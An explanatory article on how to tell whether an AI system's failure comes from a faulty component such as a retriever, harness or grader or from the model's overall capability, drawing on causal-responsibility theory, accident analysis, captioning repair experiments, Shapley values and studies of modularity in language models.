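# Attributing AI system failures to components or to overall capability

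## AI systems, their parts, and the two ways to explain a failure

Failure attribution means finding out why an artificial intelligence (AI) system got a task wrong. Engineers do it to decide what to fix, and safety testers do it to interpret bad scores. The two most common competing explanations are that a particular part of the system went wrong, such as the search tool that fetches documents, or that no particular part broke and the task was too hard for the system's underlying model. These explanations lead to different repairs and forecasts, and a wrong answer alone seldom shows which is right.

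Suppose a company has an assistant that answers staff questions from the company's own documents. An employee who works four days a week asks how many days of leave she gets. One page of the handbook gives full-time staff 22 days. Another gives part-time staff a proportional share, rounded up. Four-fifths of 22 is 17.6, so the correct answer is 18. The assistant answers 22, and a test that compares its answers with a key marks it wrong.

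At least four histories would leave exactly this record:

- The search step fetched the page on full-time leave and missed the page on part-time staff.
- The search found both pages, but the software that assembles material for the model cut the text at a length limit, and the part-time page fell off the end.
- The company gave everyone 22 days this year. The answer is right and the key is out of date.
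- Both pages reached the model, and it failed to put the two rules together.

In retrieval-augmented generation, a search component called the retriever picks passages from a store of documents, and a language model writes an answer from them. *Seven Failure Points When Engineering a Retrieval Augmented Generation System* (Barnett, Kurniawan and colleagues, 2024) catalogues faults from three such systems. It separates cases where the answer ranks too low for the retriever to return it, cases where the retriever finds the answer but it never reaches the model, and cases where the model receives the answer but fails to extract it. Scoring may also be unreliable. On a set of biomedical questions, the paper's automatic scorer was harsher than human raters, though the raters were not biomedical experts and the scorer may sometimes have been right.

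### What a system is made of

The central part of an AI system is the model, a neural network. It consists of simple processing nodes, called neurons, arranged in layers, and each connection between neurons has a strength, called a weight. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains that training adjusts the weights when the network makes mistakes, so the model learns from examples rather than from hand-written rules. After training, the weights stay fixed until someone trains the model further.

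Most leading models are transformers. A transformer takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and carries a list of numbers for each token, called the residual stream, from layer to layer. Attention heads move information between tokens. In the leave question, a head might carry "four days a week" to the place where the model is about to produce a number. Multi-layer perceptrons then process the information that has arrived at each token. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes this division of labour in detail. Heads and perceptrons both read from the residual stream and add to it. At any layer, the stream equals the token's starting numbers plus everything that earlier parts have added, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026).

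A bare model only turns tokens into more tokens. The harness, which many writers call a "scaffold", is the software around the model that lets it carry out tasks. According to *Harness-Bench* (Yao, Tan and colleagues, 2026), a comparison of seven harnesses, it organises prompts and context, gives the model access to tools, tracks the state of the job and handles errors. The harness also determines what goes into the context window, the largest number of tokens the model can take in at once. Earlier systems reached this limit sooner. One that Barnett and colleagues studied, a tutor for university students, answered more accurately with a window of 8,000 tokens than with 4,000. *Harness-Bench* let the input grow to 200,000 tokens before the harnesses began to trim it, so a handbook page would rarely be cut today, but a long job can still reach the limit.

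Tools are programs that the model can call, such as a search engine or a database query. An agent is a system that uses tools to plan and act over many steps, and in some systems several agents pass work to one another. The model runs on servers, where a timeout can ruin an answer just as bad reasoning can.

All of this together is the system, which people often confuse with the model. In the safety report's example, GPT-5 is a model, and ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat interface, web access and content processing. Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, screened 896 academic papers and more than 80 regulatory and technical documents and found no clear, consistent distinction between the two terms. They propose defining the model as the trained parameters plus the architecture, and the system as the model plus everything else,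 including at least an interface for inputs and outputs.

The benchmark (a fixed set of tasks) and the scorer (whatever compares the output with the success criteria) are outside the system, but a score depends on them as well as on the harness. In *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Claude's developer Anthropic, evaluating an "agent" always means evaluating the harness and the model working together. The guide also uses the term "evaluation harness" for the software that runs the tests, which is outside the system.

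The most important division for locating a fault is between external and internal components. An external component (a retriever, a tool, another agent, the harness) has its own inputs and outputs, which an engineer can usually log, read and replace with a corrected version. Someone looking into the leave question can check the log to see whether the model received the part-time page. An internal component (a neuron, an attention head, a layer) is harder to examine because its output is a set of numbers added to a running sum with the outputs of many others. To learn what it contributes, researchers have to interfere with those numbers, for instance by ablation, which means removing or neutralising a part to see what changes. They also need the model's weights, which many developers don't release. An evaluator who can reach a commercial model only through its public interface can therefore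 test the retriever connected to it but not its attention heads.

### What the two explanations claim

Component attribution is the claim that a particular part caused a failure, so that correcting that part would have prevented it. Because the claim is about something that did not happen, it needs a causal test to support it. It predicts, first, that a local repair should help. If someone pastes the part-time page into the prompt by hand, the assistant should answer 18. Second, tasks that do not use the faulty part should be unaffected by the fault, both before and after the repair. If the retriever caused the failure, the same assistant should translate a letter as well as it would with a working retriever.

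Capability attribution is the claim that a failure is what one would expect from the model's overall ability. If this explains the failure on the leave question, pasting in the handbook page should not change the result. The model should also struggle with equally difficult tasks unrelated to the handbook, such as working out a train fare from a price list and a discount rule. A more capable model in the same harness should get both right. These predictions have content only if someone can rate difficulty without first looking at which tasks the model fails. They also assume that "overall ability" refers to something real. The relevant evidence is for a general capability factor, a single statistical dimension that accounts for much of the variation between models across many benchmarks.

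Even when the search, the tools and the key check out, a failure may come from a narrow gap in the model rather than a limit on its overall capability. Jiang, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, describe a customer-service agent at the delivery company Keeta whose developers retrain it on its own confirmed failures. They count a failure against the model only when the tools were valid and the same error recurs in the same context. Five rounds of this training cut the rate of confirmed failures in test conversations from 6.42% to 1.97%, compared with 4.60% for GPT-5.4, the frontier model that the agent was meant to replace. The model's size stayed at 31 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that include its weights). Its accuracy on simulated cases rose only from 93.0% to 94.1% and stayed below GPT-5.4's. Many of the model's own failures therefore seem to reflect a lack of practice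 that targeted training could fix, and are weak evidence of a ceiling on its ability. The figures are the company's own and another AI model did the inspecting, so they are better treated as an illustration than as a measurement.

A model may also have what it needs to do a task but not use it. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) asks whether language models do badly at finding the step that ruined another agent's run because they lack the capability or because they fail to express information they already encode. Elicitation is the effort to get a model to show the ability it has, through prompts, tools, a better harness or further training.

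A broad decline can also be mistaken for a loss of overall capability. In the spring of 2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, complained that it had become less intelligent. Stella Laurenzo analyzed 6,852 of its session files and, as InfoQ (2026) reports, found that the depth of its reasoning had measurably declined, as it would with a weaker model. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three changes in the product around the model. On 4 March, the company lowered the default setting for how much the model reasons before it answers. On 26 March, it introduced a bug that discarded the model's earlier reasoning on every later turn once a session had been idle for an hour. On 16 April, it added an instruction to keep answers short, which a later test found lowered performance by 3%. Each change affected a different share of users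 on a different schedule, so together they looked like a general decline. The models behaved as before for customers who used them directly through the programming interface. This is the company's account of its own product, but the interface is a good control because a real loss of ability in the model should have appeared there too.

### Other possible verdicts

Sometimes a failure comes from how the parts work together and no single part explains it, which is called an interaction failure. Kästner, Kang and Apel (2021), in *Feature Interactions on Steroids*, retell a case from an image-captioning system with three learned parts: one detects objects, one writes candidate sentences, and one ranks them. The system captioned a picture of a teddy bear "A teddy bear sitting on top of a computer", though the picture showed no computer. The detector had plainly made a mistake. Yet when researchers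 corrected its output by hand, the new caption described a person wearing glasses and holding a teddy bear, and the picture showed no person. Kästner and colleagues point out that in tax software, fixing a faulty part never makes the whole less correct, because each part has a specification that defines correct output. Learned parts have no such specification, and they can come to rely on patterns in each other's output. Document assistants show something similar. *A Systems-Level Analysis of Sensitivity, Robustness, and Stability in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) reports that fetching more passages made the right one more likely to reach the model, but answer quality peaked at a moderate number of passages and then fell.

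A failure can also come from a faulty test. Claude Opus 4.5 at first scored 42% on CORE-Bench. Then an Anthropic researcher found a grader that rejected "96.12" because the key had "96.124991…", along with ambiguous instructions and tasks whose random results nobody could reproduce exactly. After the fixes, the score was 95%. Anthropic switched to a less restrictive harness at the same time, so the 53-point gain reflects both changes. The company's rule of thumb is that when a frontier model fails every one of many attempts at a task, the task is probably broken. This seems sound for tasks that their authors believe current models can do. On a benchmark designed to be beyond current models, however, repeated failure is what we would expect if the models lack the capability.

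Investigators also need to rule out chance, because the same system can pass a task on one run and fail it on the next. A system that succeeds 75% of the time will pass three runs in a row only about 42% of the time. A single failure on such a task needs no special explanation, though the 75% success rate may need one.

When the evidence does not establish what caused a failure, "undetermined" is a valid finding and often the right one, but many schemes for sorting failures have no such category. *RAGExplorer* (2026) runs an ordered series of checks on each wrong answer and assigns one primary fault. It checks retrieval before the model's use of what it received, so an answer that suffered from both is recorded as a retrieval fault. The breakdown in *Graph Topology Meets Energy-Driven Pathfinding* (2026) needs the same caution. In 149 of 200 wrong answers (74.5%), the retriever had returned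 no document with the needed evidence. Attributing those failures to the retriever implies that the model would have answered correctly with the evidence, and the count does not show how often that is true. *AgentAudit* (2026) allows for secondary causes beside the primary one. Jiang and colleagues go further by replaying failures, where they can, while varying the model, the instructions and the tools independently. They label a failure "multi-cause or unknown" when the replays do not isolate a cause.

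### What turns on the choice

The most immediate effect of attributing a failure is to determine what gets repaired. In the scheme of Jiang and colleagues, a fault in the instructions means rewriting them, a tool fault goes to the engineers, and a judging error means recalibrating the judge and discarding the label. Only a fault in the model's own behaviour leads to retraining. They are this strict because a model trained on failures caused by a broken tool will learn to work around the tool. Courts also have to attribute faults. Sun and colleagues cite the Chinese case of AlienChat, an application whose developers a court convicted of producing obscene material. The court attributed the fault to the developer of the system rather than to the underlying model because it found that components of the system had elicited the material.

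Whether a failure is attributed to a component or to overall capability also changes what evaluators can infer about risk from a score. Suppose a model fails a test of whether it can break into a computer network. If the harness crashed halfway, the low score provides no reassurance. If the task was beyond the model, the score is reassuring, but only until a more capable model replaces it. *AgentAudit* makes a related distinction between an agent that stays secure because it reasons correctly and one that does so because its capability is limited.

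Failures of capability should fade as models improve, so Anthropic often builds features as bets on what models will be able to do in a few months. But upgrading the model won't fix a broken part elsewhere in the system. Waiting for a better model would work for the company with the leave question if the trouble was weak reasoning. If the retriever keeps missing the part-time page, a better model still has no way to know the rule, and the most it can do is reply that a page seems to be missing.

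## What it means to say that a component caused a failure

The usual test for a cause is counterfactual. A caused B if B would not have happened without A. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, trace definitions of this kind back to the philosopher David Hume. Component attribution applies this idea to a part of an AI system. A repair test checks whether the part caused the failure by correcting it, for instance by adding the part-time page to what the retriever returned, and seeing whether the failure disappears.

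A repair to one component's output has to leave everything else unchanged. If the engineer rewords the prompt while pasting in the page, they can't tell from a correct answer which change mattered. The corrected output also has to be something the component could have produced. No page of the handbook contains the sentence "staff on four days get 18", so an engineer who pastes it in has done the model's work as well as the retriever's.

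Chockler and Halpern express such questions as a causal model, which is a set of variables with an equation for each. For the leave question, let R be 1 if the retriever returns the part-time page, M be 1 if the model can combine the two rules, and C be 1 if the answer is correct. Each is 0 otherwise. Then C = R × M. A repair sets one variable to a chosen value and leaves the other equations unchanged. If R is 0 and M is 1, setting R to 1 changes C from 0 to 1, so the retriever caused the failure.

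### When two parts are at fault

Now suppose that R and M are both 0. Either fault alone is enough to produce a wrong answer, so the answer will be right only if someone fixes both. Repairing only the retriever isn't enough because the model still mixes up the rules, and switching only to a stronger model isn't enough because it still doesn't receive the page. By the plain test, neither fault caused the failure, which can't be right.

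If an evaluator pastes in the page that the retriever missed and the system still answers wrongly, the evaluator concludes too much by recording a capability failure. The result shows that the missing page was not the only obstacle, but the retriever is still broken.

Chockler and Halpern test each part under changed circumstances. Suppose a candidate wins an election by 11 votes to 0. No single voter made the difference, but if five had voted the other way, the result would have been 6–5 and any remaining supporter could have reversed it. They define a part's degree of responsibility as 1/(N+1), where N is the smallest number of other changes needed before the outcome depends on that part. Each voter in the 11–0 election therefore has a degree of 1/6. In the leave question with two faults, one fault must be repaired before the other becomes decisive, so the retriever and the model each have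 a degree of 1/2. With three faults, each sufficient for failure, the degree would be 1/3.

A failure can also need both faults, in which case repairing either one is enough. Suppose the retriever returns last year's leave page along with this year's, and the model ignores the dates. Filtering out the old page would fix the answer, and so would a model that reads dates. Each part then has a degree of 1, like each of the winner's supporters in a 6–5 vote. A part's degree shows how much else has to change before repairing that part helps. The degrees are not shares of the blame, since here they add up to 2.

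Deciding whether a fault counts as a cause is harder when it never had the chance to do damage. In an example Chockler and Halpern discuss, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it, and Billy's would have done so a moment later. A model with variables only for the two throws and the bottle doesn't distinguish between the throws. If it also has variables for whose rock hit, Suzy's throw is a cause and Billy's has a degree of responsibility of 0.

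The leave question with two faults has the same structure. The part-time page never reached the model, so the model never got to the step where it would have combined the rules badly. If we add a variable for that step, the retriever alone caused this wrong answer. The version with this variable explains the past answer better, but the version without it is a better guide to repairs, because the model's weakness will make the next answer wrong as soon as the retriever works.

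Some evidence suggests that the graded account matches how people think. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a survey of social-science research on explanation, describes experiments by Gerstenberg and Lagnado that used a triangle-counting game to study how people judge individual members' responsibility for a group's result. Chockler and Halpern's account predicted those judgements better than either the simple counterfactual test or a model that scored each player by the size of their error. This is a reason to expect readers to understand a graded verdict, but it doesn't show that engineers who follow one will choose better repairs.

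All of this assumes that the investigator knows the facts. For when the facts are uncertain, Chockler and Halpern define the degree of blame, which is the average degree of responsibility across the possible situations, weighted by their probabilities. In their example, ten marksmen fire at a prisoner, but only one rifle holds a live bullet and nobody knows which. The marksman with the live bullet has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but each has a degree of blame of 1/10.

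They define blame as expected responsibility, averaged over what someone believed before acting. They add that the same average is of interest after the event, which is when an evaluator would use it. Suppose an evaluator thinks it 60% likely that only the retriever is broken and 40% likely that the model is too weak as well. In the coarse causal model, the retriever's expected responsibility is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 1/2 = 0.8, and the model's is 0.4 × 1/2 = 0.2. Both figures depend on how accurate the 60% and 40% estimates are.

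### Accidents in which no part failed

A repair test also presumes that someone can say what the corrected part would do. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, has studied accidents in which this is unclear. Her book *Engineering a Safer World* defines a failure as a part's inability to perform the intended function described in its requirements. If a driver brakes too late to avoid the car in front, the brakes have not failed, because nobody designed them to stop a car in that distance. Leveson distinguishes component failure accidents from component interaction accidents, in which parts that all satisfy their own requirements produce a loss together.

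One of Leveson's examples is Mars Polar Lander, a spacecraft that NASA lost in December 1999. Sensors in its legs were meant to detect touchdown so that the software could shut off the engines. When the legs unfolded during the descent, the sensors briefly gave a false signal, as they normally did. The software treated the signal as a landing, which is what its engineers understood such signals to mean, and cut the engines too early. In her account, the legs and the software both met their requirements, but the designers had overlooked how the two would interact.

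John Casani, who chaired the review board, was more critical of the software. In *Testimony Before the House Science Committee* (2000), he said that the code intended to ignore early signals "was not properly implemented", which sounds like an ordinary broken part. Leveson's *The Role of Software in Spacecraft Accidents* suggests how both descriptions could be true. The flight software had to protect against a premature touchdown signal, but its detailed requirements did not mention the false signals from unfolding legs. The software met those detailed requirements but fell short of the general one.

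The physical explanation is an inference, because the spacecraft sent no data during its descent and the board could not exclude other causes. Casani reported that in ground tests most of the false signals lasted long enough for the software to accept them. If the engines shut off at 40 metres, the lander would have hit the surface at about 22 metres per second instead of the planned 2.4.

If the board was right about the engines, the counterfactual test identifies more than one cause. Either software that discarded the early signal or sensors that sent no signal while the legs unfolded would have prevented the crash. A successful repair shows that changing a part would have been enough to prevent the failure, but not that the part was defective. In an AI system, too, "fixing X would have helped" is a weaker claim than "X was broken".

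A repair test on the parts also doesn't explain why nobody caught the problem. The review board at JPL, the NASA laboratory that managed the mission, reported that before the landing a safety team had listed a premature touchdown signal as a possible failure, but was then reassured by the contractor's description of the software and its testing. Leveson argues in *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* that accident models should go beyond assigning blame and cover social and organisational factors such as these.

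Backup components don't necessarily prevent failures. The Ariane 5 rocket, which Leveson's article discusses, exploded on its first flight in 1996 after its main guidance computer and the backup both shut down, as their designers intended, on the same unexpected input. An identical backup protects against random breakdowns but not against design errors, because it has the same ones as the original.

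Several papers apply these ideas to AI. Leveson's method of hazard analysis maps which parts of a system control which others, then looks for commands that would be unsafe to give or to omit. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control in AI* (2025) uses it to argue that a system could cause harm even if every AI in it operated exactly as its training shaped it. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) goes further and calls it impractical to understand failures in complex systems by splitting the systems into components, because the interactions need analysis too. Component tests can miss interactions, but they can still be informative, as the captioning experiment below shows. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), which draws on the same theory, lists as an open question whether the theory's usefulness will extend to AI systems.

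The problem is worse for learned components because they lack specifications. If a tax program computes the wrong deductions only because it received the wrong income, Kästner and colleagues would blame the component that computed the income. A wrong output from a learned component need not be a bug, because its developers expect some errors and may be happy with 30% correct answers on a hard enough problem.

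### The image-captioning experiment

*On Human Intellect and Machine Failures* (Nushi, Kamar and colleagues, 2017) addressed the lack of specifications by having people supply the corrected outputs. Earlier researchers had replaced parts of vision systems with human input to measure how much each part's imperfections reduced the system's performance. Nushi and colleagues wanted to learn which repairs, and in what combination, would improve the whole system most.

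They studied the captioner that produced the teddy bear captions. Its detector has a vocabulary of only 1,000 common words. Its language model, which is much simpler than today's, passes the 500 likeliest sentences to the reranker, the final part. Only the detector and the reranker can use the image.

The researchers drew 1,000 images at random from a standard collection and paid online workers to rate the system's captions from 1 to 5. A caption was satisfactory if a majority gave it a 4 or a 5. Other tasks had workers correct the output of each part:

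- **Detector:** workers added missing objects and activities to the word list and removed wrong ones.
- **Language model:** workers marked sentences that were not fluent or made no sense, and the researchers removed them. The workers did not see the image, since the language model could not see it either.
- **Reranker:** workers saw the image with the system's ten best captions in random order and picked up to three. The caption with the most votes became the new output.

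After each correction, the researchers ran the remaining parts of the system on the corrected output, and workers rated the new captions. To repair all three parts, they worked from first to last so that each correction took account of the earlier ones. The whole sequence cost $1,850.

| Parts repaired | Satisfactory captions | Gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8% | – |
| Detector | 68.0% | 10.2 |
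| Language model | 59.3% | 1.5 |
| Reranker | 73.6% | 15.8 |
| All three | 86.9% | 29.1 |

Improving the reranker helped more than improving the detector, contrary to what the system's designers had assumed. Nushi and colleagues attribute this to entanglement, which means that parts influence one another so closely that their separate contributions to an error are hard to tell apart. A better word list from the detector is useful only if the language model can build a sensible sentence from it. The reranker comes last, so its corrections go straight into the final caption. It also had a lot to correct, because the top ten captions included one that workers found acceptable for 80.8% of the images, but the system often chose a different one.

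An image-captioning system described a picture with no blender as "A blender sitting on top of a cake". The detector had wrongly listed "blender", though with a low score of 0.57. The language model then wrote an implausible sentence around the word, and the reranker chose that sentence despite the low score. In this example of entanglement, all three parts contributed to the failure, and their outputs do not show how much each one mattered.

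Some repairs made the results worse, which Nushi and colleagues call non-monotonic error. Correcting only the activities in the detector's list lowered the share of satisfactory captions from 57.8% to 57.1%. That drop could be noise in the ratings, but five automatic scores, which compare the captions with ones that people wrote, also fell. Correcting objects alone gave 69.1%, slightly more than the 68.0% from correcting objects and activities together. This is probably because the language model couldn't form sensible sentences with some of the corrected activities and produced phrases such as "A woman holding an office". The teddy bear caption got worse in a similar way, because the language model gave a low probability to a bear wearing glasses and put in a person. So a part may have been faulty even if repairing it doesn't help, because later parts may have depended on its mistakes or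 been unable to use the correct output.

The gains in the table are hard to compare because workers could improve some components more than others. When they stood in for the reranker, they looked at the picture and chose the best caption, which is close to doing the system's whole job, and a real reranker may never be that good. Workers correcting the language model could only delete bad sentences, not write better ones. The language model's gain of 1.5 points is therefore a poor guide to its importance, and Nushi and colleagues conclude that work on the detector needs to be paired with a more capable language model.

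The parts may also interact substantially, even though the three separate gains add up to 27.5 points, close to the joint gain of 29.1. Helpful and harmful interactions can cancel out across images. After all the repairs, 86.9% of captions were satisfactory, whereas the original top ten held an acceptable caption for only 80.8% of images. Reranking the original sentences could hardly have achieved that, so some of the improvement probably came from earlier repairs that gave the reranker better sentences to choose from.

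Even when people corrected every part, 13.1% of the captions remained unsatisfactory. In one case, the detector's vocabulary did not include the word "guitar". In another, the word list correctly included "horse", but the language model assigned the scene too low a probability to describe it. Limits like these are closer to a lack of capability than to a malfunction, although a larger vocabulary alone would fix the "guitar" case.

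### Dividing the gain between parts

When several repairs together raise a success rate, a common way to divide the gain among them is the Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 for dividing a group's winnings among its members. A part's Shapley value is the average rise in the success rate when engineers repair that part, taken over every order in which they could repair all the parts.

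In symbols, write v(S) for the success rate after repairing the set of parts S. With n parts, the value of part i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the sum covers every set S that leaves out i, including the empty set. The first bracket is the fraction of orders in which exactly the parts in S come before i. The values always add up to the total gain, and a part whose repair never changes anything gets zero.

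An example assistant succeeds on 40% of its tasks. Part A is its retriever, and part B is its model, which engineers "repair" by substituting a stronger one. Fixing A alone raises success to 50%, fixing B alone raises it to 45%, and fixing both raises it to 90%. Fixing A adds 10 points if done first and 45 if done second, so A's value is the average, 27.5 points. Fixing B adds 5 points if done first and 40 if done second, so B's value is 22.5 points. The two values add up to the full gain of 50 points.

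These shares are easy to misread. Someone who sees 27.5 points next to "retriever" may expect to gain 27.5 points by fixing it, when fixing it alone gains only 10. The two separate gains come to 15 points. The other 35 appear only when engineers repair both parts, and the Shapley value splits them evenly, 17.5 to each. Most of the gain therefore belongs to the pair. A second assistant could have exactly the same shares without any interaction at all:

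| | Neither fixed | A fixed | B fixed | Both fixed | Share of A | Share of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parts depend on each other | 40% | 50% | 45% | 90% | 27.5 | 22.5 |
| Parts act independently | 40% | 67.5% | 62.5% | 90% | 27.5 | 22.5 |

A team that can make only one repair would do well with the independent assistant and badly with the interdependent one. Testing each repair separately can also mislead. An evaluator who sees the stronger model add only 5 points in the interdependent assistant might conclude that capability was not the problem, but the same upgrade adds 40 points when the retriever works. The same can happen with a model and its harness.

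The Shapley value also loses a distinction that Chockler and Halpern's degrees of responsibility preserve. If a failure involves two faulty parts and both need fixing, each part's Shapley value is 1/2. Each value is also 1/2 if fixing either part is enough, because the first repair gets all the credit and each part comes first in half of the possible orders. The degrees of responsibility are 1/2 each when both parts need fixing and 1 each when either will do, so an engineer can use them to determine whether one repair is enough.

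With two parts, the simplest remedy is to publish all four success rates so that anyone can work out the shares. The work grows quickly with more parts, since three parts have eight combinations of repairs and ten have 1,024. For the captioner, Nushi and colleagues' table of the complete sequence covers five of the eight combinations. It omits the one in which the detector and the language model are repaired together, the pair they single out in their own diagnosis.

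## Modularity: whether the system has separable parts to blame

Modularity is the degree to which a system divides into parts that do distinct jobs and have little effect on each other. Blaming one part for a failure makes sense only if the system has parts that can fail separately. If every part contributed a little to everything, no single part would be responsible for a failure, and fixing the failure would change many other results too.

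### Senses of modularity

Engineers usually use "modularity" to mean a property of the design. A modular program consists of parts with defined interfaces, so a programmer can replace one without rewriting the others. The retriever in the leave question is a module in this sense, since the company could swap it for another product. An interface determines the route by which one part can affect another, but not how strong the effect is. The image captioner's three parts had clear interfaces and still depended on each other's mistakes.

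In *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962), the economist and computer scientist Herbert Simon called a system nearly decomposable if interactions between its parts are weak compared with those within each part. In a building with well-insulated rooms, for example, the air within a room reaches an even temperature in hours, while differences between rooms last for days. So whether parts count as separate depends partly on how long one observes the system. A bad retrieval may spoil only one answer in a question-answering system, but an agent that saves the wrong page to its notes and works on for hours will carry the error into its later work.

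The philosopher Jerry Fodor had a stricter notion in *The Modularity of Mind* (1983). His modules are fast, automatic systems for jobs such as vision, and they can't use knowledge from the rest of the mind. For example, two equal lines in an optical illusion still look unequal after you have measured them. Fodor thought general reasoning was not modular in this way.

Parts of a neural network may specialise even if nobody designed them to. In *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025) distinguish this emergent modularity from architectural modularity, which engineers build in.

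Attributing a failure to a component requires that a fault in one part leave most other functions intact. This doesn't require Fodor's isolation, but a clean interface isn't enough. The standard test in neuroscience is double dissociation, in which damage to one part impairs function A and spares function B, and damage to another part does the reverse. *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (Saha, Bergen and Khosla, 2026) calls this the gold standard for establishing modularity. Both results are needed. If damage ruins a model's arithmetic but not its grammar, arithmetic may just be more fragile, so that damage anywhere would have impaired it first.

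### Evidence that language models specialise

Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) provide some of the most detailed evidence in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*. They studied four abilities that rely on different networks in the human brain: language, formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and computer code), physical reasoning and social reasoning. They ran 46 tasks on six open models with 24 to 123 billion parameters, all released in 2024 or early 2025.

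Each task consists of pairs of very similar inputs with different right answers. For example, "The keys on the table" should be followed by "are", and "The key on the table" by "is". The researchers kept only the pairs on which a model got both answers right, and they required a model to get both right on at least 60% of a task's pairs.

They then looked for the neurons responsible for the right answers. The direct way is to take one neuron, give it the activation (output value) it has on the alternative input, and see how far the model's preference between the two answers shifts. With more than a million neurons per model this would take very long, so they used attribution patching, which estimates all the shifts at once:

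score of a neuron = (activation on original input − activation on alternative input) × gradient

The gradient is the rate at which the model's preference changes as the neuron's activation changes. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 2.0 for "keys" and 0.5 for "key", and each extra unit of activation adds 0.4 to the model's preference for "are" over "is". The activations differ by 1.5, so the neuron's score is 1.5 × 0.4 = 0.6. A neuron scores zero if it has no influence on the answer or if its activation is the same for both inputs.

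For each task, Han and colleagues listed the top 0.1% of neurons, or 1,311 to 2,523 neurons depending on the model. They measured the overlap between two lists as the number of neurons on both divided by the number on either. The overlap averaged 12.9% for tasks in the same domain and 3.0% for tasks in different domains.

An overlap of 12.9% means that two tasks in the same domain share roughly 23% of their top neurons, so most of a task's top neurons are not shared even with a closely related task. The 3.0% overlap is small but far above the about 0.05% expected for two random lists of this length. The domains therefore use mostly different neurons but are not completely separate.

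To check that the listed neurons matter, the researchers took the top neurons for one task and replaced their activations while the model did another task, using activations from the second task's alternative input. Across 2,070 combinations, accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 percentage points when the two tasks belonged to the same domain and 2.5 points when they did not.

| Domain of the altered neurons | Number of tasks | Loss on other tasks in the domain (points) | Loss on tasks in other domains (points) |
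|---|---|---|---|
| Formal reasoning | 20 | 32.0 | 3.0 |
| Language | 8 | 20.4 | 0.5 |
| Physical reasoning | 9 | 16.0 | 4.1 |
| Social reasoning | 9 | 7.9 | 2.0 |

The 25.9 figure is weighted toward formal reasoning, which supplies 380 of the 580 same-domain combinations. Counting the four domains equally gives about 19. The evidence for social reasoning is weak. Losing its neurons did more damage inside the domain than outside, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.074). There was also no significant difference between how much social tasks suffered from losing their own neurons and from losing those of other domains (p = 0.146). These results give an evaluator little basis for blaming a failure on a "social reasoning module".

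The separation also holds best when few neurons are altered. When Han and colleagues altered the top 5% of neurons in one of the models, Qwen2.5-32B, instead of the top 0.1%, accuracy fell by 43.0 points within domains and by 16.6 points across them. The losses also depend on the kind of ablation, because the replacement activations push the model towards the wrong answer. Setting the neurons to zero instead reduced the loss within formal reasoning from 32.9 points to 6.2 in that model, though the domains were still separable.

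Tasks in the same domain tend to share vocabulary, and seven of the nine physical tasks use the same prompt template, so neuron overlap might arise without any shared reasoning. To test this, the researchers tried to recover the four domains from the wording of the prompts alone. The best of four measures of wording scored 0.39 and neuron overlap scored 0.78, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Wording therefore probably explains some of the pattern, but not most.

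They also ran the analysis on GPT-2, a small model from 2019. It does well on the language tasks but fails nearly all the reasoning ones, usually because it prefers the same answer for both inputs in a pair. Its language tasks shared neurons with each other, but the three kinds of reasoning hardly separated. This suggests that the separation in the larger models is not built into the tasks or the method. It also means that the one model that lacked the reasoning abilities had no clear reasoning module to blame for its failures.

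### Evidence for distributed processing

The opposite view also comes from brain research. In the 1920s the psychologist Karl Lashley removed pieces of cortex from rats and tested them in mazes. He found that their performance depended far more on how much tissue he removed than on where he removed it, and he called this mass action. Critics replied that rats find their way through mazes by sight, touch and smell, so a larger wound destroys more of the senses they can use. If language models worked by mass action, a fault anywhere inside one would look like a general loss of ability, and no one could attribute the failure to a particular internal component.

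Early tests of trained networks gave mixed results. In *Are Neural Nets Modular?* (2021), Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber searched for the weights that a network needs for a given function, and found some specialisation but little reuse. A network that had to add two separate pairs of numbers tended to learn addition twice, with different weights for each pair. Such a network has no single "adder", so correcting how it adds one pair would not correct how it adds the other.

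Hanna and colleagues found something similar in five language models. For each of ten tasks, they looked for the circuit, the smallest part of the model that can do the task when everything outside it is disabled. Circuits for grammar-like tasks overlapped little with circuits for reasoning and factual recall, but they also overlapped little with one another. When the researchers used one task's circuit to do another task, though, grammar circuits did better on other grammar tasks than on reasoning tasks, and reasoning circuits did better on other reasoning tasks than on grammar tasks. The low overlap among grammar circuits need not conflict with the results of Han and colleagues, whose language tasks overlapped by only 9.9% on average. That is well above their 1.0% overlap with other domains, but too low to suggest a unified language region.

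Whether a model appears to have separable parts depends heavily on how finely its abilities are divided. In *Decodable But Not Detachable*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and Mukherjee (2026) examined three models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. They compared four domains at a time and counted a neuron as strongly selective if one domain accounted for more than 60% of its activity. When the domains were groups of academic subjects, such as biomedicine and the humanities, none of 939,008 neurons qualified, even though a simple classifier could identify the subject from the model's activations more than 85% of the time. When the domains were English, Spanish, Chinese and computer code, about 1% of neurons qualified. Zeroing the 2% of neurons most selective for Chinese in Mistral-7B made the model far worse at predicting Chinese text but left its English almost unchanged.

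Armstrong and colleagues think that specialised neurons form only where parts of the training data use different tokens. Chinese and Python share few tokens, whereas biology and physics questions come in the same academic English. Han and colleagues' results seem to conflict with this, since the physical and social tasks are both in ordinary English, but the two teams measured different things. Armstrong and colleagues measured how active a neuron is on a topic, while Han and colleagues measured how much it affects a choice between two answers, in models at least three times as large. It seems quite possible for a model to have no biology neurons and still have neurons for certain kinds of inference.

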